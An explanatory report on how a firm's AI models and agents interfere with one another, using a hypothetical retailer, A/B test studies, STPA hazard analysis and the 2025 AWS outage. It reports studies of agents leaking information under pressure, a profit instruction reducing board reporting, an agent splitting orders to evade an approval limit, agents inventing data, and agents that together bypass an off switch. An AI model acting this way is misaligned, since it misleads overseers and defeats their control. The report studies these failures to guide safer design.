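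Agents disclosed information improperly in 16.5% of cases when none of the three influences was harmful. The rate rose to 60.1% with two harmful influences but fell to 50.3% with all three. The other two kinds of harm followed the same pattern, as did five of the six models. The researchers suggest that a third harmful influence may add little or conflict with the others, but they didn't test this explanation.

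Good influences could also make behavior worse. When an agent had harmful memories, adding a supportive supervisor and cautious colleagues raised the overall rate of harmful behavior by 14.5 percentage points, with increases in all six models. The study doesn't explain why. A firm can't estimate an agent's behavior in a new setting by adding up the separate effects of its parts, just as Calder couldn't add up the effects of the discount and the advertising.

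Obedience, rather than a tense atmosphere, may explain much of the headline increases, because some of the harmful supervisors asked outright for restricted material or told the agent to act before getting approval. Only the worker agent could take actions, while its colleagues just sent messages. Workerville is good evidence that one agent's messages can make another unsafe, but it doesn't test several agents acting on the same customers or stock.

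A local objective can have a similar effect without any pressure from colleagues. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave a model the same business scenarios with and without an ordinary instruction to maximize profit. With the instruction, the model rated problems as less severe, and the share it reported to the company's board fell by 13.9 percentage points. An equally forceful instruction about safety caused no comparable shift. If each of a firm's agents has a profit or cost target, each may withhold a little of the information managers need to notice a joint problem.

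### Can separate roles make agents safer?

Human organizations often divide work to prevent harm, as when one employee orders goods and another approves the payment. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system that writes documents. One agent drafts the text, another checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 writing tasks, the checking agent rejected 52% of the 733 drafts it evaluated for at least one unsupported claim.

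In one task, the system had to write a literature review from a list of search results that contained only titles, names and short extracts. The first draft invented themes. After several rejections, the drafting agent refused to make anything up, although nobody had instructed it to refuse, and offered four alternatives.

This design is promising, but the study doesn't show that the system is safer than a single agent, because Waites didn't test one. Accepting and rejecting drafts at random would also produce the nearly even split that he treats as a sign of real quality control. To confirm that the quality control worked, independent experts would have to check whether the rejected claims were false and the accepted ones true. A person also supervised the work throughout, and the system wrote the paper about itself from its own records.

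Review may have looked more useful here than in the software teams because the checking agent had the easier task of comparing a sentence with a source. A reviewer looking at one-eighth of a sepsis program can't easily tell how many patients the finished program will miss.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with pairs by giving six models 49 harmful requests, either directly or through a manager agent that could pass the work to a subordinate. In the test without software tools, pairs running on four of the models carried out more of the requests than a single agent did. But pairs running on Claude carried out only two, compared with ten for Claude alone, because the manager usually refused or removed the harmful part. Pairs running on Kimi carried out ten, compared with 12 for Kimi alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

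The manager agents worked under pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agents didn't face, so some of the increase for the other four models may have come from the pressure rather than the delegation. Claude's improvement is more impressive because it happened despite that pressure. Adding a second agent can create another chance to refuse, or it can lead the first agent to leave refusing to the second. Which happens seems to depend on the model and how the roles are designed.

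### From the laboratory to a firm

Anthropic's experiment with one codebase most closely resembles a firm's separately deployed agents, since its three agents started out unaware of one another and had different instructions. But they worked on the same software, so they soon found signs of one another. If Calder's pricing and marketing agents interact only through customers, each would see only a change in sales. They would be less likely to fight, but also less likely to discover the problem and agree to a truce.

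The experiment also gave agents unusually wide control over the computers they used. A firm can prevent much of the obstruction by giving each agent only the permissions its job requires, but it would still have to deal with legitimate actions that work against each other, such as a price cut and a large order. All three agents in the experiment ran on the same model. Two copies of Mythos 5 may reach a truce more easily than two agents from rival companies, or an agent and an old stock-control program that can't read messages.

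The results about teams apply less directly to a firm's separate models, which have no common task. These models do have narrow jobs, though, and it can easily happen that nobody is responsible for the joint result. But we can't estimate the size of any such effect at Calder from the ethics gap in a simulated consultancy, because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and safety conflicted, and many tasks in a real firm involve no such conflict.

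There is much less public evidence from real firms. Anthropic writes that a behavior it observed in real-world deployment inspired the test with incompatible instructions, but gives no details of what happened or what damage it did. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that AI played a part in some of the outages in November 2026. AI tools had uncovered more security flaws than technical staff could safely fix, and some of their hurried fixes caused systems to fail. This was not a case of a firm's agents interfering with one another.

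## How often do a firm's models interfere, and how can the firm find out?

Most of the failures described so far come from accidents, simulations or examples built to produce a conflict, so they are a poor guide to how often a firm's models interfere. A sceptic could reasonably argue that they seldom do. A new font on the checkout page has nothing to do with warehouse shifts, and most pairs of changes in a large firm are about as unrelated. Such failures are also not unique to software. Hirshleifer analysed what one division of a firm should charge another in 1956, and sales departments promised more than factories could make long before either had computers.

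The best evidence for this view comes from A/B tests, in which a firm divides its customers at random into two groups, makes a change for only one of them and compares the results. Large companies run hundreds of these tests at once. Most customers are in several, so analysts can check whether the effect of one change depends on another.

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) describes such a check on four unnamed products, each with hundreds of tests a day and millions of users. For each product, Microsoft picked one day and compared every pair of tests running that day on every measure it tracked. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but there were hundreds of thousands of combinations of a pair and a measure. Three products had no detectable interactions. In the fourth, 1 in 50,000 combinations had one. None of these interactions made a change clearly help alongside one version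 of the other test and clearly hurt alongside the other version, so they would rarely have led a team to the wrong decision.

According to Microsoft, researchers at Meta also found interactions were not a serious problem. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) says that the interactions firms do find are more often bugs than real effects.

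A rare interaction can still be large. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, agrees that most are small but describes two LinkedIn tests on a page that leads to paid subscriptions. One test changed a message on the page and the other changed the layout. The usual analysis showed that the best new layout raised the subscription measure by 26.2%, but with the old message in place, the same layout raised it by 48.6%. The best message alone raised it by 62.3%, and the two together raised it by 96.0%. Gains of 5% and 10% normally compound to 15.5%, as *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) explains, so the pair should have raised the measure by about 141%. Hosseini transformed the measure before publishing it, so the exact shortfall means little, but the usual figure for the layout was clearly misleading.

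In another LinkedIn case, three machine learning models served nearly the same users. The standard reports credited all three equally for the improvement, but a joint analysis identified one as the main cause.

### A shop with many more interactions

Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2024), in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, reached a much less reassuring result. At a large e-commerce company, they studied 27 tests that mattered to managers, along with the 50 other tests that overlapped most with each. The data covered 384 tests and nearly 1.8 billion visits. On average, 21.4% of the overlapping tests interacted with the main one, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Accounting for the overlaps significantly changed the estimated effect in 71% of the 27 tests, often for the worse. In 68%, the usual analysis showed a positive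 effect, but the corrected effect was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

Abbasi and colleagues disagree with Microsoft partly because their methods differ. They chose the tests that overlapped most, used a looser threshold and had enough data to detect tiny effects. Their correction also relies on which changes each visitor encountered, and visitors encounter a change to the checkout page only if they get that far. A search test could therefore seem to interact with a checkout test just because it works differently on people who are ready to buy. Microsoft avoided this problem by comparing groups it had formed at random.

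So 21.4% is probably too high an estimate of real interactions, and 0.002% is too low because it includes only interactions strong enough to stand out among hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed a change that had a 10% effect alongside one version of another test and an 11% effect alongside the other.

*Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) cites the e-commerce result in arguing that firms should centrally plan overlapping tests on shared components. Central planning seems sensible for a page that several teams edit, but excessive for a whole firm.

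### What reaches both groups

These studies test for one kind of effect, in which one change alters how the same customer responds to another. Much of the harm in earlier sections happened differently. At Taobao, the new main search lowered in-shop sales whichever ranker the shops used, so a check for interactions would have found almost nothing. The full effect of fewer notifications took a year to appear in some Facebook users. Knight's router failed once, after three separate mistakes, and a search for hazards before launch is more likely than statistics from an ordinary day to find that kind of failure.

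A/B tests are also unreliable when a change shown to one group affects the other. Suppose Calder has 100 heaters left, all of which will sell this month, and 1,000 customers are looking at them. Calder shows half of the customers a new advertisement. That half buys 70 heaters, and the other half buys the remaining 30. The advertisement seems to have more than doubled sales, but Calder has sold only the 100 heaters it would have sold anyway.

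Calder could detect the problem by changing how many people see the advertisement. If the advertisement has the same relative pull on buyers each time, the gap between the groups will be about 12 heaters per 100 customers when 10% see it, 8 when half do, and 6 when 90% do. With unlimited stock, the gap would stay the same. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) reports that the measured difference also shrank in LinkedIn's advertising business, where budgets are limited, as the company extended changes to more users.

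Shared training data can also carry effects between the groups. Suppose Calder's recommender earns $10 per visitor, and a new one that also recommends unfamiliar products to see which sell would earn $12 if it served everybody. Calder gives each recommender half the visitors and retrains both on all the sales records. The old one learns from the new one's sales of unfamiliar products and earns $11. The new one generates only half as much of this data as it would if it served everybody, and earns $11.50. The measured gain is 50 cents instead of $2, so Calder may discard the better model.

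Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a global recommender system. The company promoted recently published items to users in some countries. Among the other countries, engagement with such items was higher where people's tastes were more similar to those in the chosen countries. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison isn't fully rigorous.

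Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, measured the error in a simulated video platform that ranks videos by combining two predictions, whether a person will finish the video and how long they will watch. Si compared two ways of weighting these predictions. One led the platform to show more long videos, which changed the training records. When both versions of the platform trained on all the records, the estimated effect on watch time was wrong by 0.059 on average. That is more than six times the typical variation between runs, so repeating the test would have given nearly the same wrong estimate.

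Training each version only on its own records removed most of the error but made the results erratic. When Si compared two identical versions this way, 65% of the tests showed a significant difference in watch time, although only about 5% should have. Si's solution keeps all the records but gives more weight to those that the version being trained would probably have produced. This cut the average error to 0.005, but in 45% of tests, identical versions still appeared to differ in the share of short videos.

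### Two models, four groups

A firm can test a pair of models by running every combination of their old and new versions. Suppose Calder has a new pricing model and a new recommender, and randomly assigns 160,000 customers to four equal groups, one for each combination. The table gives profit per customer.

| | Old recommender | New recommender | Effect of new recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pricing | $10.00 | $10.40 | +$0.40 |
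| New pricing | $10.60 | $10.50 | −$0.10 |
| Effect of new pricing | +$0.60 | +$0.10 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50.

Each new model helps on its own, but the two together earn less than the new pricing model alone, so Calder should launch only the pricing model. If the teams ran ordinary overlapping tests, each team's result would be an average across the old and new versions of the other team's model. The pricing team would measure a gain of 35 cents and the recommender team a gain of 15 cents, so both would launch their models.

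Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If each group has *n* customers and profit per customer has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ/√*n* for each team's average effect and 2σ/√*n* for the interaction. With a standard deviation of $30 and 40,000 customers per group, the standard errors are 15 cents and 30 cents. The 50-cent interaction is less than two standard errors from zero, so an analyst would probably dismiss it as noise. Measuring it as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many customers.

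Spotify's *Metric interaction effects* notes that when testing every combination, each additional experiment doubles the number of groups, so ten models would need 1,024. Spotify therefore favors checking for interactions afterwards, in tests that happened to overlap. Some companies check all pairs of tests overnight. Checking afterwards works only if one change doesn't affect who enters the other test. Hosseini describes a LinkedIn case in which a change to one kind of notification raised the share of members who entered another notification test from 4% to 21%. The members who entered because of the change may have differed from the rest, so the groups were no longer comparable.

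### Longer and larger comparisons

A test with four groups won't reveal slow effects if it ends after two weeks. To detect them, a firm can keep a small group of customers, perhaps 2%, free of all changes for a year. Comparing them with everyone else gives the combined effect of everything the firm launched, including interactions that nobody suspected. But it doesn't identify which models were responsible, and if the changes are good, these customers get worse service for a year. The new models can also still affect these customers, because they buy from the same stock as everyone else, and because their old models may pick up the new models' effects if they retrain on everyone's records.

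To measure the effects models have on each other through shared stock, Calder could assign whole regions to the old or new models, provided that each region has its own warehouse. In the heater example, regions with and without the advertisement would each sell their 100 heaters, and Calder would correctly conclude that the advertisement had not increased sales. Each region's models would also have to train only on that region's records. The results would be less precise than if Calder assigned customers individually, because it might have a million customers but only 20 regions, and one cold week in the north could outweigh the effect of an advertisement.

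Calder could instead switch all its customers back and forth between the old and new models. This doesn't require separate warehouses, but Brennan and colleagues note that effects carry over from one period to the next. Heaters that the new model orders in one week are still on the shelves when Calder switches back to the old one.

Some checks don't involve customers. In a replay, engineers run a new model on recorded requests and compare its choices with the old model's. They learn where the models disagree, but not how people would have responded to choices they never saw. A simulation can estimate those responses, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about people.

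*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods to study models that choose advertisements and bid for space to show them. In its simulation, replaying the old model's records showed that the new model would have picked a different advertisement in 80.1% of them. When the new model trained on its own records and only the old model's records on which the two agreed, its behavior was about 13 times closer to that of a model trained without interference than when it trained on all the records.

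They then ran a live trial, in which a model trained on all the shared records paid 9.73 per click in local currency, compared with 19.58 for a reference model trained before the records were mixed. Although the clicks were cheaper, the difference means that the test misjudged how the new model would perform alone. However, the trial covered one advertiser for three days, and the margins of error overlap. A model trained without any of the old model's records also paid only 10.74, so something other than sharing may have caused much of the gap.

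The crudest method is an alert on a measure of the whole firm. Microsoft recommends product-wide measures when engineers test changes to infrastructure. An alert can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, but only once something has gone wrong, and it doesn't identify the cause. How early it comes depends on the measure. Calder's total of heaters in stock and on order jumped from 1,300 to 6,300 on the day the operations model placed its order, four weeks before the heaters arrived. An alert on total profit would have come much later.

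### Gains that don't add up

Managers may suspect interference when the gains their teams report add up to more than the firm's gain, and sometimes they are right. If Calder's two teams had each tested their new model alongside the other team's old one, they would have reported gains of 60 and 40 cents, or $1 in total, but the two new models together add only 50 cents.

The total can be too high even when no changes interact. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), a paper from Airbnb, studied this bias in the total effect of launched features. Firms launch the changes that do well in tests, and some of those did well by luck. Suppose Calder tests 100 changes that all do nothing, and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point. Two or three will look like significant improvements, with an average measured gain of about 2.3%. If Calder launches them, it will count a total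 gain of almost 6%, although its sales haven't changed.

*Overcoming the winner's curse*, from Amazon, corrects the total by combining each result with the company's prior beliefs about how large such effects usually are. If those beliefs are accurate, the corrected total is right on average. A simpler check is to test the launched changes again and count every new result, good or bad. If the new total matches the firm's overall gain, selection probably explains the original gap. If the new total is still higher than the overall gain, interactions are one possible cause, but the gains may also have faded or the market may have changed.

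### Counting models and agents

A firm can't test a pair of models if it doesn't know it has them. Uber has counted its models and agents, but Instagram had only incomplete lists until Meta built a central register.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how common this problem is. *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a forecast from Gartner, a research company that sells businesses advice on managing technology. Gartner predicts that the average very large company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from 15 in 2025. It also found that only 13% of organizations think they have the right controls for agents. Because the forecast is for a 10,000-fold increase in three years, it must depend heavily on what Gartner counts as an agent.

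*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat. Of these, 64% used three different tools for running agents, and 21% relied on checking agents' spending afterwards, with no way to stop it in real time. Among companies with 10,000 or more employees, 18% had no way to stop it. An agent can also do a lot of damage without spending much. The 21% represents about 22 companies, and people who answer a technology site's survey may not be typical.

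None of these tests or surveys measures how often deployed models harm one another. To calculate that rate, a firm would need a complete list of its models, a record of incidents, and a way to judge which incidents would not have happened if the other models had not changed. The list alone would be useful, because the firm could start by testing pairs of models that share stock, customers or training records.

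## Can testing each part show that the whole is safe?

Testing every pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Calder's four models form only six pairs, but Uber's 5,000 could form about 12.5 million, and some failures happen only when three or more parts interact. Most teams therefore test their own models and assume that the whole system works if each part does.

Testing each part is enough to establish some properties of the whole. For example, engineers can find a machine's weight by weighing each piece and adding the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out when this works. Each part must operate independently and behave the same way alone as it does in the system. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and it must be enough to study interactions between two parts at a time. Calder's stock of heaters doesn't meet these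 conditions, because discounts, advertising and orders all affect one another through sales.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably without any part failing. Sensors in the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown, and the software was designed to shut off the engines when it received that signal. But the legs also normally produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, and the software responded by shutting off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

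Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses this accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) to separate reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its own requirements. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The lander's legs and software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the accident. A system with unreliable parts can be safe if it stops in a harmless state when a part fails.

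Leveson and Thomas describe a less costly case from Washington State. A car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When drivers parked these cars on ferries and the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the cars, which blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Anyone testing the device on land would have found nothing wrong.

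The same thing can happen with people's decisions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The ramp at Zeebrugge didn't suit the ship, so the crew filled tanks at the front to lower the bow. The officer who normally watched the doors close had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep to the timetable. According to Leveson, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the schedule didn't know how their decisions affected one another, although each decision made sense given what they knew.

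Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. If every airline chose its own best arrival time, too many planes might reach Heathrow at 5 p.m. Air traffic controllers space out the arrivals, even though this gives some airlines a worse schedule. At Calder, no person or program is responsible for keeping the total number of heaters within what the company can sell.

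### Call waiting and call forwarding

Telephone engineers faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s and 1990s, which they called the feature interaction problem. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation. One common version of call forwarding sends calls to another number when the line is busy. Each works well alone, but if a customer has both, a second call triggers two conflicting responses.

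The phone company can settle this with a rule, such as playing the tone first and forwarding the call if the customer doesn't answer within 15 seconds. Testing either feature more thoroughly wouldn't produce that rule, because somebody has to decide what the customer wants.

Some conflicts are harder to find because the features belong to different people. Suppose Ana blocks all calls from her phone to a certain number. She then calls Ben, who has forwarded his phone to that number, and her call reaches the blocked number. Checking either customer's settings alone would not reveal the conflict. A phone company with 50 features would have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to check.

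### Looking for hazards before an accident

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis. Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before an accident, for the ways a system could cause harm. Calder could apply the method's four steps to its heaters.

First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be anything the people affected find unacceptable, including lost money or wages. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. For Calder, one hazard is having more heaters in stock and on order than it can sell in a season. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a component at this stage, because a hazard such as "the forecast is wrong" would steer the analysts away from other causes.

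Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what, with an arrow for each command or piece of feedback. Calder's diagram would show the pricing, marketing and operations models all influencing heater sales, with no arrows between the models.

The analysts then take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it is harmful.
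- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Leveson and Thomas say that this list is provably complete. Each entry has to include the circumstances that make a command unsafe, because nobody would have built a command that was always unsafe. For example, ordering 5,000 heaters is fine before a cold winter but unsafe while sales depend on a temporary discount.

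Finally, the analysts trace why a person or system might give that unsafe command. Training slides by Thomas (2025) list causes including wrong or delayed feedback, conflicting commands and missing communication with another controller. Calder's operations model would order too many heaters because its sales records don't include discounts. The analysts can then require that the model be given information about every discount before it makes a forecast.

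According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every cause that older methods found in all the comparisons so far, plus many others, and took less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how the company adopted Leveson's framework for its production systems. Google also uses a related method, CAST, to study past incidents. Researchers at MIT have applied STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including systems that support doctors' decisions.

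### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a 14-hour disruption on October 19 and 20, 2025, after two copies of the same program interfered with each other. The program was ordinary automation, not AI, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the incident in enough detail to try STPA on it.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services need. Computers find it through address records, which convert its name into the numerical addresses of working servers. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

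Late on October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it was still applying the plan, the Planner wrote many newer ones, and a faster Enactor applied one of those everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main record in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the faster Enactor had started a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, so the record lost all its addresses. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

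In STPA's terms, the loss is that customers can't use their software, and the hazard is an address record that doesn't point to working servers. The diagram would show three Enactors changing the same record without exchanging messages. Leveson and Thomas note that this arrangement lets controllers act quickly but makes them hard to coordinate. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe command to an Enactor's two main actions.

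| | Applying a plan | Deleting a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Traffic keeps going to failed servers | Old plans pile up |
| Given when harmful | An old plan replaces a newer one | The record in use loses its addresses |
| Wrong time or order | An Enactor applies a plan long after checking it | Clean-up starts while another Enactor is still applying an old plan |
| Wrong duration | Only some records get the new plan | Some old plans remain |

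The third step is the most likely to have exposed the flaw, because it would have made analysts consider when an Enactor might delete a plan that was still in use. The fourth would then have led them to delays and the lack of communication between Enactors. Testing a single Enactor would not have revealed the problem, because the failure required two.

Such a table is easy to fill in when we already know what happened, so it doesn't prove that STPA would have found the flaw, though it might have. AWS runs a huge number of programs, and most entries in most tables would never matter. An engineer who considered the deletion of a plan in use could reasonably have dismissed it, since every Enactor checked that its plan was new. AWS had also planned for Enactors that updated a record at the same moment.

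A fairer test is to give analysts a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some of these cases only STPA found the cause, though they don't say how many cases there were.

Engineers had restored the address record by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the failure began. Most of the disruption came afterwards, as other automatic systems reacted to the failure and the recovery. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect them all. With so many to reconnect, attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Later, a backlog delayed the network settings of new servers. Health checks registered this delay as a fault and took working equipment out of service. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m.

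### Contracts between components

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe by checking its parts separately, even when the parts affect one another. They write a contract for each part, stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If each assumption is covered by another part's guarantee, they can check every part against its own contract and draw a conclusion about the whole system.

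Calder's pricing model could guarantee to enter every discount in a shared calendar before the discount starts, assuming the operations model reports stock correctly. The operations model could guarantee to report stock correctly and ignore discounted weeks in its forecasts, assuming the calendar is complete. Each guarantee depends on the other, but the proof isn't circular if each model's guarantee for today depends only on what the other did on earlier days. If both have kept their guarantees through yesterday, both will keep them today, and the same argument covers tomorrow.

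Calder would then never order heaters because of a discount, but it could still order too many because of a burst of advertising, which neither contract mentions.

Writing contracts might also have exposed the flaw at AWS. The clean-up was safe only if no plan in use was many generations old. The Enactors didn't guarantee that, because they checked a plan's age only before they started to apply it.

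Learned models are hard to specify in this way. Calder can't write an exact rule for a correct demand forecast, so the guarantee has to be statistical, such as an error below 10% on 19 days out of 20. That guarantee assumes that future data will resemble the test data, but other models can change the data. Agents are even harder to specify, because nobody can list everything they might do.

A firm can instead enforce a guarantee with simple code around the model. Calder may be unable to prove anything useful about its forecasting model, but it can prove that a short program rejects every order above a fixed cap. The program could still let through a bad order within the cap.

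*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that existing techniques for constraining agents don't certify whole systems, since each deals with a single agent or a single turn. It looks for guarantees that hold with a stated probability, even if agents built on the same model tend to fail together. How much this tendency matters depends on the system's design. If a job needs four agents and each breaks its contract on at most 1% of jobs, all four keep their contracts on at least 96% of jobs, whether or not they tend to fail together. But if two agents check the same document, a tendency to fail together can cancel the benefit of the second check, as with the two Citigroup checks that depended on the same missing data.

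### Two agents and an off switch

Some safety properties may not carry over from individual agents to a group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system does. Safety researchers want agents to have corrigibility, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigibility is not compositional.

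In one example, two agents in a firm each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can bypass the marketing manager's off switch and launch its campaign, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign. Both agents want to maximize the firm's profit but are unsure what each campaign would earn. The manager knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

For an agent on its own, waiting gives the manager a chance to stop a bad campaign but also a chance to stop a good one by mistake. Let μ be the profit that the agent expects from its campaign, σ the standard deviation of its belief, and β a measure of how error-prone the manager is. If its belief follows a normal distribution, the agent waits when

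|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent defers if it is unsure enough. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48, which is below the limit, so each would defer if the other campaign were off.

Each agent also expects the other's campaign to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the profit is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the campaigns would earn alone. Suppose agent 2 launches. The difference that agent 1's campaign then makes is

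0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Because the campaign gets only part of the budget, the variance falls to 0.32 and the limit for waiting falls to 0.16. Agent 1 is now too confident to wait, so it launches. By the same reasoning, agent 2 launches if agent 1 does. Waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. Both launching is the only pair of choices that neither agent would change alone.

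Agrawal and colleagues also proved that corrigible agents stay corrigible together if their joint profit is the sum of their separate profits. Even a fixed bonus for running both campaigns can invalidate this result. A firm can't assume that joint profit will equal that sum when its models share customers or a budget.

The example has some convenient features. An expected profit of 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, the agents can't talk to each other, and each rates its own campaign highly and the other poorly. The researchers say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining profits. A firm could prevent this version by technically blocking both agents from launching without approval.

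Conformity can also make a group worse than its members. In simulations reported in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), individually aligned agents influenced one another's opinions until the group settled into a stable misaligned state. But groups may be more reliable than their members, as Waites argues for systems that separate drafting from checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether any theory can predict which will happen.

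### Testing agents in stages

In 2025, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, identified six ways that groups of agents can fail inside one firm. The table uses their examples, which are all invented.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| An error spreads from agent to agent | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 as 105,000, and others buy materials and book trucks to match |
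| Agents misunderstand a message | An engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal |
| Similar agents share a weakness | Five fraud checkers built on one model all miss the same trick |
| Agents conform | A planning group adopts the first confident proposal |
| Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% |
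| Agents' goals conflict | One agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to keep money out of stock |

In the last example, the finance agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. As at Citigroup, a limit on each order doesn't limit the total.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group in four stages. The agents first work on simplified problems in a simulation, then in a realistic but isolated copy of the business, and then in a small pilot with extra human supervision. The fourth stage is full use with continued monitoring. If a stage's results don't match those of the stage before, the firm should find out why before going further.

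Every stage of testing can miss problems. A short simulation can miss behavior that develops as agents adapt to one another, and the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear when it ends. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. A group that fails on 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, but that doesn't help with a failure that never occurred in the simulation, since any multiple of zero is zero. They also recommend deliberately causing problems, for example by giving agents contradictory goals or adding a malfunctioning agent.

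A 2026 follow-up by Reid and colleagues matches such failures with controls. It describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Four agents were organizing an event when one invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label showing who created the file and from what source would have helped.

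The follow-up also cites a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. In another study it cites, which covered more than 350 language models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. These numbers support testing agents together, but they don't measure how many failures the four stages would catch before launch.

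### Which control stops which failure

Firms also need controls for the failures that testing misses. The main ones stop different things.

| Control | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One owner per decision | Conflicting commands | The owner's mistakes and side effects on other decisions |
| Shared limit | Reasonable actions that add up to too much | Harm that the limit doesn't measure |
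| Rate cap | Sudden surges and fast feedback loops | Slow drift |
| Automatic halt | Harm that continues after a warning sign | Harm without a warning sign |
| Staged release | Faults that appear quickly in ordinary use | Rare faults and effects that need full scale |

Giving each decision one owner would have prevented the original conflict at AWS. If only one Enactor at a time could change a record or delete its plans, a slow Enactor could not have overwritten a fast one's work. This arrangement is less resilient, because when the owner fails, another Enactor has to take over and must first confirm that the owner has stopped. For closely linked decisions, such as Calder's price and service level, a firm can merge the models under one objective. Otherwise, it could let several models make requests but allow only one to place the order.

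A shared limit, such as the proposed cap on Calder's heaters, works better when several models make separate decisions that add up.

Rate caps give people time and can keep a system from overwhelming itself. Suppose a program can reconnect 1,000 servers a minute, divides its effort equally among all waiting servers, and abandons any attempt after ten minutes. If 8,000 servers are waiting, it reconnects them all in eight minutes. If 50,000 are waiting, no attempt can finish in time, so the program works at full capacity without reconnecting any of them. AWS recovered from a similar state by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that managed its servers. It has since promised to limit incoming work in its network system based on queue length.

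Automatic halts can cause harm themselves. AWS's health checks automatically take equipment out of service when it seems faulty, and during the outage they removed equipment that worked. Engineers had to turn off part of this system to restore capacity. AWS now plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove in response to health checks. Shutting down an AI agent may leave any agents it started still running, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown on to them and giving every agent a time limit.

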